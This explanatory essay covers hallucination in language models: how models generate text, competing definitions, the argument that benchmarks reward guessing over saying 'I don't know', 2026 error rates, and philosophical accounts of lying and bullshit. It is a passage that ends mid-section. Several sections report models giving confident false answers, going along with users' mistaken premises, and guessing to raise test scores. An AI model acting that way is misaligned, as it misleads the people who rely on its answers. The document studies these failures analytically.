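# Hallucination and bullshit in language models, and their effect on what people know

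## How language models produce statements, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that generates text a small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and get advice. Much of what the models produce is true, but some is false and written in the same fluent, confident prose. Computer scientists usually call such a false statement a hallucination. Some philosophers prefer to call it bullshit, meaning speech or text produced without concern for whether it is true.

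In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which it presented as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for representing the differences among many genomes, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues describe in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024). None of the chatbots said the abbreviation was unfamiliar or asked what field it came from, as a person who had never seen it probably would have.

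The case raises three questions. Why did the programs give a specific wrong answer when they could have answered "I don't know"? Is that answer a mere error, a hallucination, a lie or bullshit? And how does it affect what a reader knows if they have no reason to doubt it?

Two of the three expansions the models gave have the right initials, and all three sound like things that exist in statistics, finance and retail. The models had evidently learned what the expansion of an abbreviation looks like, but they lacked, or failed to use, the fact needed to answer the question.

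### How a model generates text

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the lengthened text until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

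p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. No term in the formula refers to truth.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a large web of simple processing units with adjustable connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the strength of these connections whenever the model makes a mistake in training. Engineers do not write in rules of grammar or lists of facts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that the statements in this text are not labelled true or false, so the model learns facts only indirectly. For example, "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" far more often than "Lyon" does, so a model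 that predicts well will also get the capital right. The model has much less text to learn from when the subject is a rarely mentioned piece of genomics software.

A language model usually picks the next token partly at random, a step called sampling. Suppose that after "PGGB stands for" a model gives "Polynomial" a probability of 10 per cent and "PanGenome" 6 per cent. It may pick either, so the same question can get different answers. If it picks "Polynomial", it predicts every later token based partly on that word, and the rest of the phrase has to fit both the word and the remaining initials. Always picking the most likely token would remove most of the variation between answers but would not eliminate errors, since the most likely continuation may itself be false.

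After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to shape how it responds. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Other methods reward answers that a program can check. Post-training makes a model far more useful and removes many falsehoods, but it also introduces problems, such as rewarding the model for guessing when it might have declined to answer.

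Reasoning systems generate intermediate steps before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. The steps are also generated text, and the answer builds on them. They help when an answer can be worked out, but nobody can work out what an unfamiliar abbreviation means. DeepSeek, for example, gave its wrong expansion of PGGB with its step-by-step mode switched on.

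Web search can supply facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. A model's training data stop at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff, and contain little about obscure subjects. When a chatbot searches the web, its software adds passages from the pages it finds to the text the model is continuing. This retrieval greatly reduces false answers when the missing fact is in a document, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). It helps less when the model has to infer the answer, and the model can still misread a page or fail to resolve a conflict between the page and its training. Search also makes a second kind of error possible, because an answer can now misreport the document as well as the world.

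### Contradicting the world and contradicting a document

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, and "presents as fact" excludes fiction that a user has asked for and guesses that the model marks as guesses. "False or unsupported by its sources" is the difficult part because it combines two standards, and a statement can meet one but fail the other.

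Liu and colleagues illustrate the disagreement over what counts as a hallucination with an example. A user supplies the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might count this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who tests general knowledge would mark it correct.

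Their solution is to require anyone who calls an output a hallucination to state the standard they are judging it by. An evaluator must first choose a reference world, meaning whatever settles the truth for the task, such as a news article, an encyclopedia or the current state of a web page. The evaluator must also specify which part of that world the model could see and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Each claim in the output is then labeled true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their invented cases, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed expectations, but a summary says it exceeded them. The article is enough to show that the summary is wrong. In another, a model says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model has no source document to contradict, but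 the claim is still false because Jon Fosse won the prize. The scheme also covers programs that act on a user's behalf, so a program hallucinates if it reports clicking a "Submit" button on a page that has no such button.

A model can contradict the text it was given even when that text is only the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one D.

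A true statement can still be a hallucination if it contradicts the document the model was asked about. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", they count the answer as a hallucination, even though the Games did take place there. This makes sense when the user needs to know what the document says. A lawyer who asks what a contract says, for example, can't use an answer based on what contracts usually say, even if it is sensible.

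Researchers disagree more about claims that are merely unsupported. Liu and colleagues do not automatically count a claim as a hallucination when nothing settles whether it is true. Summarisation researchers have long counted any content that the source does not support as a hallucination, even if it is correct. The stricter rule makes sense for a reader who relies on a summary, because an added sentence misrepresents the article even if it is accurate.

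The terms for this distinction vary more than the distinction itself. Many papers call hallucinations "intrinsic" or "extrinsic". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives as an intrinsic example a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article said it approved the vaccine. Its extrinsic example is the claim that the "Parisian Tiger", an invented animal, was hunted to extinction in 1885. But the meaning of "extrinsic" has changed. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines an extrinsic hallucination in a translation as content added without regard to the source text. Bang and colleagues define it as output inconsistent with the training data. Other researchers distinguish "faithfulness" to a document from "factuality" about the world. The choice of standard determines what a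 test measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes, so a reported fall in hallucinations means little unless readers know which standard the testers used.

### Errors that resemble hallucination

Some wrong answers have a different cause and need a different remedy, the simplest case being an outdated answer. Bang and colleagues describe a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is false, but Bang and colleagues don't call it a hallucination, because the model has reproduced its sources correctly and only needs newer information. An evaluator who checks answers against the present-day world would call it one, and many published error rates do not separate outdated answers from hallucinations.

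Much the same is true when a model accurately repeats a mistake from a source, such as a popular misconception in its training text or an error on a web page found by a search. A reader who checks the answer against that source will find that the two agree.

Models also tend to go along with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* traces it to post-training on human preferences. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which a user says that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. A retrieved document identifies Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, but the model still answers "Freedstadt". The answer repeats the user's mistake that Freedonia exists and adds an invented capital. Sycophancy also makes corrections hard to interpret. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point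 out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that a model that changes its answer after an objection may only be going along with the user.

Deliberate deception is different again, because it requires saying something one believes to be false with the intention that the hearer believe it. Showing that a model had deceived someone would require evidence of what it believed and intended. A false statement alone, such as a wrong expansion of PGGB, does not provide that evidence.

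Liu and colleagues try to draw a further distinction that seems harder to maintain. They use "hallucination" only for cases where a model's internal picture of the world is wrong, and exclude cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Their formal test, however, depends only on whether the output contains a false claim. By that test, the three answers about PGGB are hallucinations regardless of what happened inside the programs. Ordinary users can't apply any other test, because they see only the output.

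### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, traces the term "hallucination" back to a 1982 report by John Tait on automatic summarising. Tait complained that a program called FRUMP found in a text whatever fitted its expectations, "regardless of what the input text actually says", and called the problem a hallucination of matches. Tait was most troubled that the program gave no sign of difficulty, and thought it would have been better for it to produce no analysis at all.

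In image processing, "hallucination" was a neutral term for all of a system's output, good or bad. Eric Mjolsness used it in 1985 for a network that generated clean fingerprint patterns from random input, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade wrote of "hallucinating" the extra pixels that sharpen a blurred face. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI, applied the word to the web addresses and mathematical proofs that a small language model made up.

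Machine translation researchers then used the word "hallucination" for fluent translations that had little to do with the original. The definitions from 2017 to 2020 that *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects mostly describe such a mismatch between output and input. The word spread to false statements in general only as models began to answer questions without a source text. As a result, an output can be called a hallucination either because it doesn't match its source or because it is false.

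In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. A language model answering a question does not perceive anything, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, urged colleagues to choose the metaphor more carefully. In medicine, confabulation is a memory error in which a patient fills a gap with a false account, without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) gives three reasons for preferring this term: it does not suggest that models have senses, it is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it does not imply malice. The term still compares a model to a human patient, though. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* limits the likeness to observable behaviour, because a language model has no memory of its own past to get wrong.

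"Confabulation" also has a narrower technical use. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The three answers about PGGB don't show confabulation in this sense, because they came from three different models. Adam Kalai's birthday is a better example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

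### Calibration, abstention, testimony and warrant

In the birthday prompt, the user asked for a date only "if you know", which invited abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"). The user would have lost nothing if the model had abstained, and abstaining would have been more informative than any of the three dates.

Knowing when to abstain depends on calibration, the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster, to take the standard example, is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70 per cent chance, even though nobody could have known beforehand which days would stay dry. A calibrated source can be ignorant, as long as its confidence is low where its knowledge is poor. In a language model, the confidence may exist only as probabilities inside the program. Müller and colleagues note that such calibration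 does not by itself reach the user, who sees the answer "15 June" but not its probability.

Philosophers use the word testimony for what a person comes to believe because a source said it. A traveller who learns from a stranger that the last train leaves at ten acquires a belief by testimony. A student who reads that PGGB is a "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and copies it into an essay appears to have done the same.

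That student ends up with a false belief. Suppose instead that a fourth chatbot had guessed in the same way and happened to produce the right answer, "PanGenome Graph Builder". The student's belief would then be true, but it seems wrong to say that the student would know what PGGB stands for, since another guess would have produced a different answer and the student would have believed it just as readily. The belief would lack warrant, which is whatever must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge, such as good grounds or a reliable source.

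## Why models give confident false answers, and how often

In the September 2025 paper that reported the birthday test, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech also offered an explanation of why models guess when they could abstain. They argue that pretraining produces some errors for statistical reasons, even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that post-training fails to remove these errors because developers measure progress with tests that reward guessing.

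### How pretraining produces errors

The argument starts with deciding whether a finished statement is valid, which is easier than writing a valid one. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume is error-free, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random.

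Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |E| be the number of plausible errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. A model that sorts badly must also write errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_sort is the share of the test that it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

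The proof covers the two ways a model can sort badly. The first is to accept errors. The model writes each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts many errors also writes them often. The second is to reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 30 per cent of the training text. A calibrated model then gives rejected statements a total probability of 30 per cent. The valid ones account for only a little of this, at most 1/|E| each, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because err_sort is the average of two shares, the share of valid statements that the model rejects and the share of errors that it accepts.

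The bound is at its strongest for facts like birthdays. Suppose a model must name one of 365 dates as the birthday of a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. There is one valid answer and 364 possible errors. The model can sort the right date from the wrong ones no better than chance, so err_sort is one half and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model that guesses all dates equally often is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

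Where text has a pattern, a model can learn to tell valid text from invalid text, and the lower bound on its error rate is close to zero. This is why large models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket unclosed. OpenAI illustrates the difference between text with a pattern and text without one using photographs of pets. A program can learn from enough examples to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph.

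A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often a model will meet facts missing from its training text. It uses the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species netted only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Kalai and colleagues use this method to estimate that if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts. The birthdays it gets wrong need not be the ones that appeared once, since it may have memorised those. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

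The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20 per cent. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million, so the simple rule is a good guide only for large collections of text. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate stays close to the share of facts that appear once, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

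Missing facts are only one cause of error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK although the word was in the question, probably because it received the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text. Some questions, such as what a well-encrypted message says, would take any computer too long to answer.

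### What post-training does to calibration

The bound limits a model only if δ is small, so it might not limit a badly calibrated one. Pretraining tends to prevent bad calibration. If a model gave too little probability to the statements it accepts, scaling all of them up would improve its predictions of the training text, and training makes improvements of that kind. The resulting model has realistic probabilities, so it has to spread its guesses over many dates when it has no information about a birthday.

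Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. Before reinforcement learning, the probability that the model gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right. Afterwards the match was much poorer.

A simple example suggests why training can make models overconfident. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60 per cent and splits the rest equally among three others, and that these probabilities are accurate. The model will be right about 41 per cent of the time if it picks options in proportion to their probabilities, but 60 per cent of the time if it always picks A. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100 per cent, though A is no more likely to be true than before. Tests of models'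 internal activity suggest that information about the uncertainty may survive elsewhere in the network, but the answer's probability no longer reflects it.

Post-training also removes many errors, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In principle it could teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues think developers have had little reason to pursue this, because most of the benchmarks used to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. For example, guessing "10 September" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model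 to grade answers from 1 to 10, but even there an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to make wrong answers cost something and to state the cost in the question. The grader picks a confidence threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

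p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model has 60 per cent confidence in an answer, its expected score for giving it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6. At t = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9 points, and at t = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary scoring.

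Examiners have long used such penalties. The American SAT and GRE once had them, and Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE and NEET entrance exams among their examples. Researchers had already proposed penalties for language models. The paper newly proposes that graders announce the threshold, and that they do so in the main benchmarks instead of building another specialised test of hallucination. If graders don't disclose the penalty, a model that answers readily scores best when the penalty is low, and one that often abstains scores best when it is high. If they disclose it, a single model can adjust how readily it answers and do best at every threshold. Auditors can check whether it adjusts by comparing its errors across thresholds.

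OpenAI shows why this matters by comparing two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table give the models' results per 100 questions, and the last three apply the scoring rule to those results.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
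| Score if errors cost 1 (t = 0.5) | −51 | −4 |
| Score if errors cost 3 (t = 0.75) | −201 | −56 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many false answers as the newer model. When the newer model answered, it was still right only 46 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for o4-mini. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten both if each error lost a point. Neither model was told of a threshold, so the lower rows show how their usual behaviour would score under the new rule, not how well they could follow it.

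### Objections to the account

Some objections concern the proof, which assumes error-free training text and, for the result about facts that appear only once, a single way of wording each fact. Kalai and colleagues reply that dropping these assumptions should only make the problem worse, since real text contains errors that a model can copy. Their assumption that the facts are arbitrary is a more serious limitation. A model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's, but it can easily infer which language people speak in a particular French village without having read it. The 20 per cent rule applies only to facts without a pattern, and nobody knows what share of users' questions are about such facts.

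*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Vempala, introduced the result about once-only facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the paper defines a "fact" as anything that the source of the training documents could have contained. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement missing from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. In the 2025 version, the set of valid statements must include the training text but may also include other truths.

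A bigger limitation is that the bound covers pretrained models, while the public uses models that have gone through post-training. Kalai and colleagues accept this and argue from it that hallucinations are avoidable. They describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use. Other theorists have proved that a related trade-off holds for many kinds of language. A model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer can therefore always reduce errors by making the model decline to answer more often, but in practice it matters how often it has to decline.

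*Incentives or Ontology* (2025) disputes the second half of the account, that models guess because guessing is rewarded. It argues that this explanation wrongly assumes a model could withhold an answer. Because a model "simply computes the next token", the paper says, rewards can change the style of what it generates but can't stop it from generating. The description of the mechanism is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make that sequence more likely after some questions than after others. The 52 abstentions in the table above came from a model that also computes the next token.

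It is less clear whether the tests cause the behaviour. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises scores on them, but they don't show that developers would have built more careful models under different tests. OpenAI itself says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and only encourage guessing. The two models it compares also differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scoring.

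*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that trains models to follow a confidence threshold stated in advance. The models largely kept their general abilities, and users could adjust the models' caution without a separate program to decide when to answer. By contrast, training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches a model only one level of caution. The experiments show that changing the reward can change when a model abstains, but they used questions with checkable answers, so they don't settle how well the method would work for essays or medical advice. Typing a threshold into a prompt may not have the same effect if the model wasn't trained to follow one.

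To abstain well, a model also needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, which calibration alone doesn't ensure. A model that gets 60 per cent of its answers right and reports 60 per cent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which questions to leave unanswered. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore measures separately how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Penalties can make a model abstain more often, but they help users much more if the model's confidence shows which answers are likely to be wrong.

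Users may not want a chatbot that declines half of their questions, and a company that builds one could lose them to a rival whose product always answers. This danger is probably smaller than the SimpleQA figures suggest, since most people don't spend the day asking chatbots for obscure facts. On that test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained more often than o4-mini and gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100, but only 2 fewer right ones. The confidence threshold for answering can also vary with the task, so that a model guesses when a user is looking for ideas but not when a user asks about a drug dose. Instead of guessing or refusing, a model can also ask what the user means, leave out a doubtful detail, or say "sometime in autumn" when it isn't sure of the date.

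Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" ignore most of these options. They also acknowledge that their formula treats all errors as equally bad, so a model would lose as many points for a wrong birthday as for a wrong drug dose. They defend the rule as a practical change that graders could adopt, and its simplicity is an advantage for that purpose.

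### Error rates in late 2026

Some tests now penalize wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, models lose points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Apart from the scale, this is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5.

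Scores have risen fast. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score only slightly above 0. By late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The newer version is also harder, because the firm has removed questions that models had mostly learned to answer. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the gains, because scores on the published and secret questions were almost identical across 86 models.

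Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, which implies that about 12 per cent of its answers were wrong and about 9 per cent of the questions were unanswered or only partly answered. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, answered 67 per cent correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* board before the revision, with a net score of 43, which implies about 24 per cent wrong. The share of false answers roughly halved between the two models, on a harder set of questions.

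The same page publishes an easily misread "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Fable 5.2's rate is roughly 57 per cent (12 out of 21), although its error rate for the whole test is 12 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest rate, 4 per cent. Even if it got nothing right, it answered at most 4 per cent of all questions wrongly.

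Which of the two is the better source depends on how much harm an error does. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the penalty for a threshold of 0.9, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about −29. For someone who checks every answer anyway, its wider knowledge may outweigh the extra errors. A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is a good source, because a model that can answer few questions can achieve it by declining the rest. The small model LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8 per cent. OpenAI had anticipated this with the example of a small model with no Māori, which can simply decline to answer a question in the language, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

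Not all developers have moved towards more abstention. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record score in June to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on its predecessor, but it also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In the model's system card, which reports the developer's own tests, Anthropic says it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model answered confidently despite being unsure. Claude Mythos 5.1 also abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. Anthropic reports that it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and that its net score was slightly lower. These results fit the claim that guessing persists because it raises accuracy, although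 a penalty of one point per error discourages only guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right.

### Why the rates differ so much

Tests of ordinary conversation give much lower figures. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports the results of OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8 per cent of the claims made by GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, were incorrect, and 5.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the figures were 1.1 and 7.3 per cent. An AI model with web access graded the responses, so its own mistakes affect the figures. The rate per response is higher partly because a response can contain many claims. If a response makes eight claims, each with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being wrong, it has about a 6 per cent chance of containing an error.

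Obscure facts, like birthdays, are harder because the training text mentions them once or not at all. Test makers also seek them out, because a question that every model can answer doesn't separate good models from bad ones. Google's ECLeKTic test, for example, draws on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when its makers collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest share of wrong answers on this test in Anthropic's comparison, at 12.1 per cent. Models make far fewer errors on well-documented subjects. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a study by Volk and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 per cent of its academic references when asked about scientific topics with a broad consensus.

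Summary tests measure how well a model keeps to a document it has been given. The model does not need to remember anything about the subject, but it can fail by misreading a sentence, joining two facts that the document does not connect, or adding something from its training. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a software vendor's comparison of models from the first half of the year, gives rates of 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on a summary test by the company Vectara. Opus 4.7 came second among the same group of models on AA-Omniscience, so its poor result on summaries is weak evidence of how it handles questions from memory.

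Step-by-step reasoning may also help with one task and hurt with another. CodingFleet reports that it made hallucinations two to three times as common. One possible reason is that models reasoning at length draw more conclusions of their own, and a strict grader of summaries will mark down any that the document doesn't state. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* found in 2024 that the company's early reasoning models left more of the test's questions unanswered than its ordinary models did. It suggested that the reasoning models might be using the extra steps to recognise what they did not know.

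With search, answering a question about an obscure fact becomes more like summarizing a page than recalling the fact. If the model finds the right page, it is much less of a problem that the fact appeared only once in its training data. Wrong or outdated pages still cause errors, which matters most for news and elections. When a search finds nothing useful, the model has only its training to rely on, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing.

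## Lying, misleading and bullshit in human speech

A student who guesses on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers writes something down without knowing whether it is true. Most people wouldn't call this lying, because a liar has to think that what they say is false. But it isn't quite honest either if the student presents the guess as something they learned. Philosophers have distinguished several ways of falling short of honesty, and they had in mind human speakers, who have beliefs and intentions.

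### Lying and paltering

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying. A person lies when they make a statement they believe to be false, intending the person they are addressing to believe it to be true.

A statement can be true and still be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. By the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true. Conversely, a person who repeats a falsehood in good faith is wrong but isn't lying. Checking whether a statement is true therefore can't establish whether it was a lie.

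Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Mary believes what she says, so she hasn't lied, but she has picked a truth that will lead John to a false conclusion.

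Philosophers disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. Thomas Carson thinks not. He imagines a witness who gives false testimony because he is afraid of the defendant's friends. The evidence against the defendant is overwhelming, and the witness neither expects nor wants anyone to believe him. In another of Carson's cases, a student tells a dean that he didn't cheat. He doesn't care whether the dean believes him, because he knows the dean punishes only students who confess. Both seem to be lying. Carson concludes that a liar must guarantee, at least implicitly, that the statement is true, but need not intend to deceive. Critics reply that the witness and the student do mean to deceive, or that nobody can guarantee a statement to people who already know it is false. The dispute concerns unusual cases. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* lists four features that are together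 enough for a lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, the speaker intends to deceive, and the speaker assures others that it is true.

Definitions of lying also differ on whether the speaker must believe the statement false, and this difference matters more for the guessing student. The traditional definition requires that belief, so it doesn't cover a speaker who has no opinion either way. Carson holds that it is enough not to believe the statement true, so on his view a student who flatly asserts a guess may well be lying.

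### Frankfurt's analysis of bullshit

In *On Bullshit* (2005), first published as an essay in 1986, the American moral philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to describe the speaker who doesn't care whether a statement is true.

One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about a great and blessed country whose founders had divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country, and he says whatever will have that effect. He isn't trying to give anyone false beliefs about American history.

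In Frankfurt's example, a man who lies by saying he has twenty dollars in his pocket misrepresents both what is in his pocket and what he believes is there. A bullshitter may misrepresent neither the facts nor his beliefs, but he hides that he has no particular interest in whether his statements are true. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt likens it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. He also thinks a bullshitter is freer than a liar, because a liar has to fit one falsehood in among truths, while a bullshitter can make up the context too. People are especially likely to bullshit when they have to talk about things they know little about, as politicians often do, and as citizens do if they feel obliged to have an opinion on everything.

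The philosopher Andreas Stokke draws four conditions from Frankfurt's essay, which Fisher (2024) repeats:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what they say is true or false.
2. The bullshitter is indifferent to what the audience believes.
3. The bullshitter intends to deceive the audience into thinking that they are not bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

Fisher's example of someone who meets all four conditions is a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The politician doesn't know whether this is true; the town may owe its good fortune to its natural resources. The politician also doesn't care whether the audience believes it, as long as they think the remark is sincere. The second condition must therefore concern the audience's beliefs about the town, since the politician does care what they think of the speaker.

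### Hard cases for the four conditions

Advertising was one of Frankfurt's main examples of bullshit, but it fits the conditions badly. Suppose the managers of a cigarette company advertise its brand as gentle on the throat because the phrase sells. They may not care whether it is true, but they do care whether smokers believe it, so they fail the second condition. If the company's doctors have told them that the cigarettes damage the throat, they are also lying, which the fourth condition rules out.

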